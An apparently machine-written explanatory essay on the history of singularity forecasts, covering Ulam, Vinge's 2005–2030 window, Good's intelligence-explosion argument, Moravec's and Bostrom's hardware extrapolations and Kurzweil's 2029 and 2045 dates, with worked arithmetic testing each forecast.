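# Transhumanist predictions of the singularity, and why some readers reject them

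## What transhumanists mean by the singularity

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of body and mind, including ageing and death. Since the 1990s many transhumanists have also predicted a singularity, a point at which people can no longer predict or control technological change, usually because greater-than-human intelligence is driving it. They have usually expected it within a few decades. Some readers take the forecasts seriously, while others reject them with hostility as wishful thinking or as religion expressed in technical language. By 2026 several heads of AI companies were claiming that the singularity had already begun.

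A transhumanist can hope that medicine will defeat ageing without expecting anything dramatic from computers. Someone who cares about the singularity in particular is called a "singularitarian". Mark Plus, one of the Extropians (a transhumanist circle of the 1990s), coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity, and its meaning later narrowed to people who want to bring the singularity about safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote up the principles of singularitarianism in 2000 and co-founded the Singularity Institute the same year. At first he wanted to hurry superintelligence along, but within months he had begun to doubt that a very intelligent machine would be benevolent by default. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he later wrote with Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as lowering the risk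 of catastrophe, so a singularitarian may be more frightened than hopeful about the singularity.

Many AI researchers hold neither view. A researcher can predict on a questionnaire that machines will do her job by 2045 without wanting to live to 300 or believing in a runaway chain of improvements. Citing "AI experts" in support of a transhumanist date, or dismissing an expert's date as transhumanism, can confuse these different beliefs.

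### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician, who died in 1957. Ulam, his friend, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without a date or quotation marks, so the phrase may be his own rather than von Neumann's. Neither that sentence nor the passage around it mentions intelligent machines.

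Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, added intelligent machines to the idea of the singularity. According to the 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the term on a panel in 1982, and he then wrote a short opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. He argued there that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his worry was professional, because he could no longer write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

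Vinge knew of Ulam's sentence, but he wrote in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought the singularity would happen because technology would produce something smarter than a human being, and the creative impulse would then no longer come from humans. So by 1983 the word already had two meanings, one about the pace of change and one about who or what does the inventing.

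### Good's argument

The reasoning behind most later forecasts is older than Vinge's article. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, published it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Laid out step by step, his argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
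2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine will therefore design machines better than any person can.
4. People designed that first machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to every successor after that.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which many people leave out when they quote the passage. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he also guessed that the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction that has held up well. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, since other machines would design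 them.

The second step is hard to deny, and the third follows from Good's definition. The first needs support from outside the argument. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) offered two reasons to think human-level AI is possible. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to simulate a machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight ought to be able to produce it faster. Critics such as John Searle reply that a simulated brain might behave intelligently and still have no mind. Chalmers sets that objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, arguing that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. That seems right for a forecast, but not for someone who hopes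 to transfer their own mind to a machine.

A good deal depends on the fifth step. Taken strictly, Good's reasoning implies that each machine in the series is better than the last, but not by how much. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series improves on its designer, yet the gains compounded forever total only about 21%. If each generation instead gained a steady 10%, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, if a number can measure intelligence at all.

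Yudkowsky stated the condition using an analogy from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions, and the reaction grows only if each fission triggers, on average, more than one other. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement makes possible. One improvement then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … improvements, counting itself. If *k* is below 1, the improvements eventually die out, with a total of 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is exactly 1, they continue at the same rate per generation, and if *k* is above 1, they multiply until they reach some physical limit.

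Good's definitions don't settle the value of *k*, so his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. He also needs to assume that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Chalmers notes that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish as in his example, or if more intelligent systems are not much better at design. He defends it by arguing that it only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over perhaps a hundred steps. That is a much weaker requirement, but it would take measurements to tell whether any real system meets it.

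A second argument, about how fast the explosion would go, often gets mixed in with Good's. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems running on those computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, by which time speed would in theory be infinite. Chalmers traces this "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. He points out that it is logically independent of the intelligence explosion and that physics would stop it well short of infinity. Manufacturing would slow it down too. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates a loop in which AI improves its own software, which has the shortest delays, from loops through chip design and chip production.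 The production loop is the slowest because it requires building new plants.

### Three meanings that do not fit together

By 2007 writers were using "singularity" for all of these ideas at once, which annoyed Yudkowsky. In a 2007 blog post for his organisation, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted the ideas into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

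He called the inventor Ray Kurzweil's school "accelerating change". Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in the past, which is too little because each advance in technology speeds up the next. Its strong claim adds that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

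Vinge's school is called the "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on them, the future will be strange in a way that better gadgets alone would not make it. The strong form of the thesis is that nobody can predict anything past that point. For example, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, to know where it would move. But this example does not support a claim that strong, because a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still safely predict that it will beat him.

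Yudkowsky put himself with Good in the "intelligence explosion" school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and quickly reaches superintelligence, before it hits physical limits.

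The core claims support one another, and a person can hold all of them, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting events that should be unpredictable under the strong event horizon claim. He is also assuming that progress will keep to its old curve after much faster minds take over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. The strong event horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, since a rapid surge to the limits of physics is itself a prediction about what happens beyond the horizon. Yudkowsky added a mocking fourth meaning to describe what he thought casual readers came away with, which was that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified "huge nerd thing" and the whole business is a geek religion.

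Only the strong form of accelerating change produces a calendar date by itself. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion both describe what follows once machines surpass people, so believers in either have to date that event some other way. They have often used hardware extrapolation, which projects when computers will match an estimate of the brain's computing power. Chalmers distrusted this method because he thought the history of AI showed that software was the bigger obstacle.

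### Which event, and what kind of date

Forecasters also give dates for different events. The first is human-level AI, the loosest of the terms, which Chalmers sets at the intelligence of an average person. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. AGI on this definition is a harder test than human-level AI, since no average person can do both a tax lawyer's work and a topologist's, though many writers treat the two as the same. Next comes a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence comes later still, and means an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests that it would exceed the cleverest human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

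Writers place the singularity at different points in the progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. In Vinge's sense, it arrives with the first greater-than-human intelligence, while in Good's sense it is the progress from there to superintelligence. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. Chalmers expected the later steps to be quicker than the first. He allowed centuries for human-level AI but decades at most for each later step, and thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable for those steps.

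Suppose that two engineers, Ines and Karl, make the same predictions about AI. Both expect programs that match an average office worker in 2031, AGI in 2036, machines that outthink the best humans in 2042, and, by 2065, a world that nobody alive today could understand. A journalist asks each of them when the singularity will come. Ines takes the word to mean machines as clever as an average office worker and answers 2031. Karl takes it to mean the transformed world and answers 2065. The journalist will report that they disagree by 34 years, although they differ only in how they define the word.

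Their forecasts would be hard to compare even if they were about the same event, because they take different forms. A single year, like Kurzweil's 2045, is easy to remember and check, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A window, such as Vinge's 2005 to 2030, shows some of the forecaster's doubt and takes longer to prove wrong. Good attached a probability to a deadline. According to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against Good's judgement, though his wording admitted that he might be wrong.

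A median can mean the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, or the middle answer in a group, and the two are easy to confuse. If half of a panel names years before 2040 and half names years after it, the group's median is 2040 even if no member thinks 2040 likely. A full probability distribution gives the most information. A forecaster might give 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, leaving 20% for later or never. In 2010, Chalmers gave a rough, partial distribution when he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades and put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. No single outcome can refute a distribution outright, so judging one fairly takes many forecasts or many years.

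Some dates also come with conditions. Chalmers makes his whole argument conditional on "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest, or deliberate ban stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Other forecasters give a date that assumes the event will happen at all, and readers easily miss how much this changes. A forecaster might think there is a 60% chance that AGI will ever exist and give 2050 as the median year if it does. Her probability of AGI by 2050 is then half of 60%, or 30%. Her unconditional median is much later, in the year when her conditional probability reaches five sixths, because five sixths of 60% is 50%. If she thought the chance of AGI ever arriving was only 40%, she could still give 2050 as her conditional median, but she would have no unconditional median because her probability would never reach 50%.

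## Vernor Vinge's window and the forecasts of the 1990s

Ten years after his piece in *Omni*, Vinge put a date on the singularity. He did so in an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways it could happen:

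- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
- A large computer network, together with its users, may "wake up" as one superhuman intelligence.
- People and computers become so closely connected that the users are in effect superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. That reason is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware. If hardware did not improve enough, those three routes would all fail.

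Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on the remarkably steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous decades. For this trend he cited *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge named specific years. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

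The window is Vinge's most careful statement and the fairest one to hold him to. He gives looser dates elsewhere in the same essay. One is thirty years from 1993, which is 2023. In another passage he wishes he were a thousand years away from these events "instead of twenty", which would be 2013.

Vinge thought the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. He never estimated how long that delay would be, so deriving the 2030 date from the hardware trend takes a good deal of judgement.

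### The signs and the doubts

Vinge predicted that critics of machine intelligence would get good press until computers were as powerful as a brain. Over time, more signs of the approaching singularity would appear. Automation would take over higher and higher level jobs until there was true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He thought the time this took had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. He had heard comic book writers worry about how to draw spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. He expected that the singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

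Most of these signs are poor tests of whether a singularity is coming, because software can eliminate jobs and the internet can spread ideas without one. Vinge was more useful on what people should expect to see if it was not coming.

In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a factor of a thousand takes about 15 years and a factor of ten billion takes about 50. Computers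 would then match the brain in 2007 or in 2042, depending on how much computing a neuron does. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Damien Broderick wrote that the window of 2005 to 2030 assumes that hardware only a hundred or a thousand times better than what existed could mimic a mind, and that the date is later if the processing happens inside the cells.

Vinge thought the singularity might never happen if single neurons had great computing power, or if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle had a sound case against machine minds. Engineers would then fail to automate the growing complexity of chip design, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would own very powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious, and progress would end in a kind of golden age. The clock speeds of individual processors did stall in the mid-2000s, which slightly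 resembles this scenario. But the main cause was heat, and manufacturers kept total computing power growing by running many processors in parallel, which counts modestly in Vinge's favour.

Vinge did not think governments could prevent the singularity, so his window makes no allowance for political resistance. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

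Vinge, the best-known early forecaster of the singularity, was frightened by his own forecast, which is hard to explain if such forecasts are wishful thinking. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and doubted that it was the scariest. Even immortality troubled him, because after a few thousand years a mind that never grew would resemble a "repeating tape loop". He thought amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI from nothing and had hoped it would also be safer, but he ended up sure only that it might give people more options.

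### The other early dates

Several other people had published dates by the end of the 1990s. *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015), compiled by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, includes a second, narrower forecast that Good made in 1970, a 1993 message by Dani Eder, and an essay that Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager in 1996. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. Moravec had argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that computers fell short of the brain by a factor of a million and that engineers could close the gap in ten years.

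| Author | Year | Date given | Milestone | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | More likely than not by 2000 | Ultraintelligent machine | Judgement |
| Good | 1970 | 1993, give or take a decade | Human-level AI | Cheap, fast components or an understanding of language; number of neurons |
| Moravec | 1978 | About 1988 | Machines that think as well as people | Hardware extrapolation, if software kept pace |
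| Moravec | 1988 | Before 2010; by 2030 | Hardware to match the brain in a $10 million supercomputer; in a $1,000 computer | Retina estimate and cost trend |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Mostly hardware extrapolation |
| Eder | 1993 | 2035 | Singularity | Hardware extrapolation; curve of world population |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Singularity | Hardware extrapolation, then ever shorter doublings |
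| Bostrom | 1998 | By about 2033 | Superintelligence | Hardware extrapolation and progress in neuroscience |
| Moravec | 1998 | About 2030 | Hardware to match the brain in a $1,000 computer | Revised retina estimate and cost trend |

The forecasts are for very different milestones. Moravec's entries for 1988 and 1998 are about hardware powerful enough to match a brain, which is a lesser milestone than a machine that actually matches one. But nearly all of the forecasters extrapolated from hardware trends, so their forecasts share the weaknesses of that method.

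### From the retina to a calendar year

Moravec's version of the method is the easiest to follow, because he had programmed robots to see and could compare their programs with the eye. In the third chapter of his 1998 book *Robot*, the estimate runs as follows:

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movements at a time, and repeats them about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection.
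3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion.

The forecaster then extends the curve of computing costs until a machine of that power becomes affordable. The fourth step is the least reliable. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got 10 trillion. Hardware dates can still look solid when the brain estimate is rough, because a tenfold error like this one moves the date by only about five years, or a little over three doublings at 18 months each.

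In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his own forecasts had changed. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the necessary computer in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s no such project was in sight, and he was hoping for a supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that and was predicting a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. In the 1998 book he predicted a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

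Moravec blamed the delays on money. For decades, AI researchers had used computers that ran about a million operations a second, because they kept moving to cheaper machines as computing got cheaper. From about 1990 their machines became more powerful, and robots began to drive long distances. Bostrom used this history to argue that AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s was no evidence against its future progress. The point is reasonable, but it also lets a forecaster attribute every missed date to a lack of money. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

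The 1988 book forecast hardware very well. It predicted a $10 million supercomputer capable of 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and Moravec reported in 2004 that Virginia Tech had built one for about $6 million. Human-level AI did not arrive with it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) used the case as a warning, in a dialogue where an imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this a misreading, since the passage dates only the computer. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, looked through the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by about 2038. Moravec therefore seems not to have made the failed 2010 prediction. His 1978 forecast is harder to excuse, because he predicted human-level machines within ten years on the sole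 condition that software kept pace.

Yudkowsky's objection to the method holds whatever Moravec meant. Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can barely measure the second and know almost nothing about the third.

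Hardware still deserves more weight than that suggests. Carl Shulman replied in the same comments that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few, and that hardware appears to account for more of the progress. Christiano had some evidence from chess. With modern software, a competitor could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the computing budget by far more than a factor of a thousand. But when he asked what it took to reach the standard of 2015, software looked much more important, because nobody could usefully scale the old programs up that far. A forecaster who extends the hardware curve assumes that people will keep inventing programs that can use the added power.

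Bostrom forecast hardware and software separately, which made his forecast easier to check. For hardware, he used two estimates of the brain's processing power. The lower was Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second. The upper was a few hundred thousand trillion, which he got by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, about six doublings below the lower estimate and seventeen below the upper. Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom calculated that hardware would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper between 2015 and 2024. For software, he offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to imitate it in fifteen years, or about 2012.

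Bostrom's hardware dates were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, as he noted in a postscript, and the fastest supercomputers passed the upper one around 2020. The advances in neuroscience he expected did not arrive on time. AI developers later trained enormous networks with backpropagation, an algorithm he had thought suitable only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons.

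### Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings

In 1996, Yudkowsky also extrapolated from hardware trends and calculated that computers would match the brain in 2021. He then added a process Solomonoff had described a decade earlier, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before.

A little algebra confirms the total of four years. Call it *S*:

*S* = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Halving every term gives 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is the original series without its first term, 2. So *S*/2 = *S* − 2, and *S* = 4. The four years, counted strictly from 2021, would have ended in 2025.

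The sum is correct, but it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling needs *g* times as much work as the one before, and the designers are twice as fast each time, then each interval is *g*/2 times as long as the last. The total is Yudkowsky's four years if *g* is 1, and eight years if *g* is 1.5. If *g* is 2, the intervals never shrink, and speed keeps doubling every two years as it did when people were in charge. If *g* is more than 2, progress slows down. The chip industry's record suggests that *g* is above 1. Bostrom reported in the 1990s that a new chip took about 400 engineers and a factory could cost over $2 billion, and that such figures had been rising for years.

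The calculation also fails if one step does not speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, with 18 months spent thinking and six months spent building and testing chips, and the chip work always takes six months however fast the designers think. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10½ months and so on, but never less than six. Ten doublings take about eight years instead of just under four. Speed still grows enormously, but it never becomes infinite. Without the fixed delay, the twentieth doubling, including the manufacture of new chips, would have to take about two minutes.

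Moravec modeled the same problem in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. In his model, *W* is the world's knowledge, *V* is its computing power, and knowledge grows at the rate *V* + 1. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, so that *V* = *W*, knowledge grows exponentially but remains finite at every date. If knowledge both improves each computer and increases the number of computers, so that *V* = *W*², then *W* = tan(*t*), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches π/2. The feedback between knowledge and computing produces a mathematical singularity only in this second, stronger version.

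Eder's population argument uses a hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling takes half the time that remains before infinity, as in Yudkowsky's doublings. World population fit such a curve for a long time, but its growth rate has fallen by more than half since the 1960s, and an infinite population was never a serious prediction. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, complained that the population curve had nothing to do with enhancing intelligence and that people confused it with Vinge's idea because both involved a singularity. He also said in this letter, first published in March 2000, that he and others had only "half-seriously" speculated about the doublings going to infinity.

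Even infinite speed might not let a machine think of anything a person couldn't. Vinge called a mind that is equivalent to a human's but faster "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight.

Yudkowsky later disavowed everything he had written up to 2001, including this forecast, and told readers to treat it as the work of a different person with the same name. Ben Garfinkel describes another missed forecast in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, writing that until at least 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result.

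### Where the dates stand in late 2026

Both of Good's forecasts have failed, as have Moravec's of 1978 and Yudkowsky's of 1996. Eder's forecast of 2035 is still open, though his population argument has failed, leaving only the one about hardware. Moravec moved his dates repeatedly, and his forecast of a $1,000 computer runs to 2030. Bostrom weakened his forecast in 2008, when he explained that he had only outlined a case and put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at under one half. With that deadline still ahead, nothing that has happened since can refute his estimate.

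Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but his window runs until the end of 2030. It could be hard to decide whether he was right, because he described the route through human–computer interfaces so loosely. A generous reader might say that a chemist with a good AI assistant is already superhumanly intelligent. But Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he plainly did not think the singularity had arrived, so high test scores are not enough to show that it has.

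Vinge called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. For his forecast to be right, an intelligence beyond the best human minds would have to exist by the end of 2030 and be driving progress much faster than people can, including the creation of still more intelligent successors at shorter and shorter intervals. As of late 2026, nobody has shown a system that does this without people directing the work, although some heads of AI companies say that the process has started. If all that exists by 2031 is a great many useful machines, Vinge will have been wrong. He described that outcome as a "glut of technical riches" that people never properly absorb.

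## Ray Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045

Vinge gave a range of twenty-five years, but Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built a reading machine for the blind in the 1970s, names exact years. He predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. People often confuse the two dates, though a person can accept the first and reject the second.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people to merge with their machines until nobody can distinguish the two. In *So what is the singularity?* (2005), a dialogue he wrote to explain the book, he predicts that machines will match human intelligence within 25 years, but calls this "just the precursor" to the singularity.

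Kurzweil's test for 2029 is the Turing test, in which a judge talks by text with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours with each of three people, and the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Computers have already passed much easier versions. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to play a character, as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations.

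Even if Kurzweil won the bet, his broader forecast could still be wrong. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay from the University of Southern California, quotes his claim that AI will match people at every human ability by the same year. A program could pass the test through conversation alone and still be unable to run a laboratory or fix a boiler.

### The law of accelerating returns

Both dates rest on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. As he set it out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the argument has four parts:

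1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so its progress speeds up exponentially.
2. As the process becomes more cost-effective, more resources go into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows.
3. Any one method, or "paradigm", supports this growth only until it runs out of potential. A new paradigm then takes over.
4. Biological evolution is such a process, and technology continues it.

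Computing is his best example. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. Those machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits.

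Kurzweil also gave the idea a mathematical form. Like Moravec's simpler model, his starts with exponential feedback between the world's knowledge of how to build computers and their power per dollar, *V*. He then adds *N*, the money people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates at a rate proportional to *N* × *V*, which produces a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution he printed simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which grows more slowly, but the curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.) Kurzweil's model never reaches infinity, whereas Moravec's stronger model did so at a definite date. Kurzweil accepts this, saying that growth will merely look vertical to people who have not enhanced their minds.

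Kurzweil's claims about progress in general are looser. He thinks the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000 would take only fourteen years, and the next twenty only seven. Bess argues in *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book, that this reasoning quickly becomes absurd if readers take it literally. But Kurzweil's round numbers suggest faster acceleration than his rule produces. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years (14 + 7 + 3½ + …), and progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate doubled every decade, the first four intervals would last about 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years, and total progress would stay finite at every date.

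A more serious problem is that nobody has a unit for progress in general. Economists' nearest substitute is productivity, and it has not accelerated. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a post for the twentieth anniversary of Kurzweil's book, US productivity grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but only 73% between 1985 and 2019. If productivity tracked technical progress, and the rate of progress doubled every decade, growth should have been about eleven times faster in the second period. Defenders of Kurzweil's law can reply that the statistics undercount digital products, which get better while they get cheaper. They do to some extent, but they would have to miss more than nine tenths of the growth in the second period to explain the gap.

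### How Kurzweil reached 2045

The date of the singularity comes from a comparison between computers and brains. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for one brain was 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he used the rounder figure of 10¹⁶, and about 10²⁶ for all living human brains together. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of the calculation from the book. With the arithmetic filled in, it runs:

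1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. By 2030 the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computation, up from a little over $10¹¹ in 2005.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new hardware will perform at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations a second. That already equals all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second.
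5. Each year's new hardware will then perform 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations a second, a billion times as many as all human brains.

Kurzweil doesn't count the early 2030s as the singularity because he thinks intelligence will not have expanded profoundly enough by then, whereas a billionfold expansion would be enough. AI Impacts could find no reason why the smaller expansion should leave human life more or less intact and the billionfold one should not. The billion is only the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion dollars. It could serve as an upper bound, by which something disruptive must surely have happened, but 2045 would then be a latest date rather than a best guess.

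The reconstruction also reveals smaller gaps. Kurzweil compares brains with the hardware produced in one year when he should use the total in use, although the two are close if computers last only a few years. He also leaves software out of this calculation. Elsewhere in the book he argues that the resolution of brain scanners is doubling every year and that models of the brain follow closely behind, so programmers will have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He never shows that this understanding will arrive as fast as the hardware, and it has not. The supercomputer he expected "around the end of this decade", with 10¹⁶ calculations a second, arrived in Japan in 2011, but effective models of the whole brain still do not exist in 2026. The AI systems that now hold fluent conversations learned to do so mainly from enormous quantities of text, so if the 2029 forecast comes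 true, it will be partly for reasons Kurzweil did not give.

Suppose he underestimated the brain by a factor of 1,000. All living brains would then perform 10²⁹ calculations a second, and the ratio in the last step would fall from a billion to a million. To restore it, $1,000 would have to buy 1,000 times as much computing, which takes ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. How long that delays the singularity depends on the doubling time:

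| Doubling time of computing per dollar | Delay | New date |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 months (Kurzweil's 2001 curve, around 2050) | 6 years | 2051 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 2055 |
| 18 months | 15 years | 2060 |
| 2 years | 20 years | 2065 |

Kurzweil is right that even a huge error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would not move his date very far, provided that computers keep doubling in power quickly.

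The pace of the doublings matters much more. To get from 10¹⁷ in 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045, computing per dollar has to double 30 times in 13 years, or about once every five months. Even from the top of AI Impacts' range for the early 2030s, which is a thousand times higher, Kurzweil needs a doubling every eight months. If computing per dollar doubled only once a year from 2032, it would reach 10²⁶ between 2052 and 2062. The 2045 date therefore requires the trend to keep getting steeper for forty years after 2005, not just continue at its 2005 rate.

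### What changed in 2024

When Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in June 2024, computing power per dollar was well below his curve. He had expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* uses data from the sequel's own appendix to put the real figure at roughly 10¹⁴, about a hundred times lower. At one doubling a year, that is a delay of nearly seven years. Reaching 10²⁶ from there would take 40 more doublings, which would last until 2063 at one a year or 2103 at one every two years.

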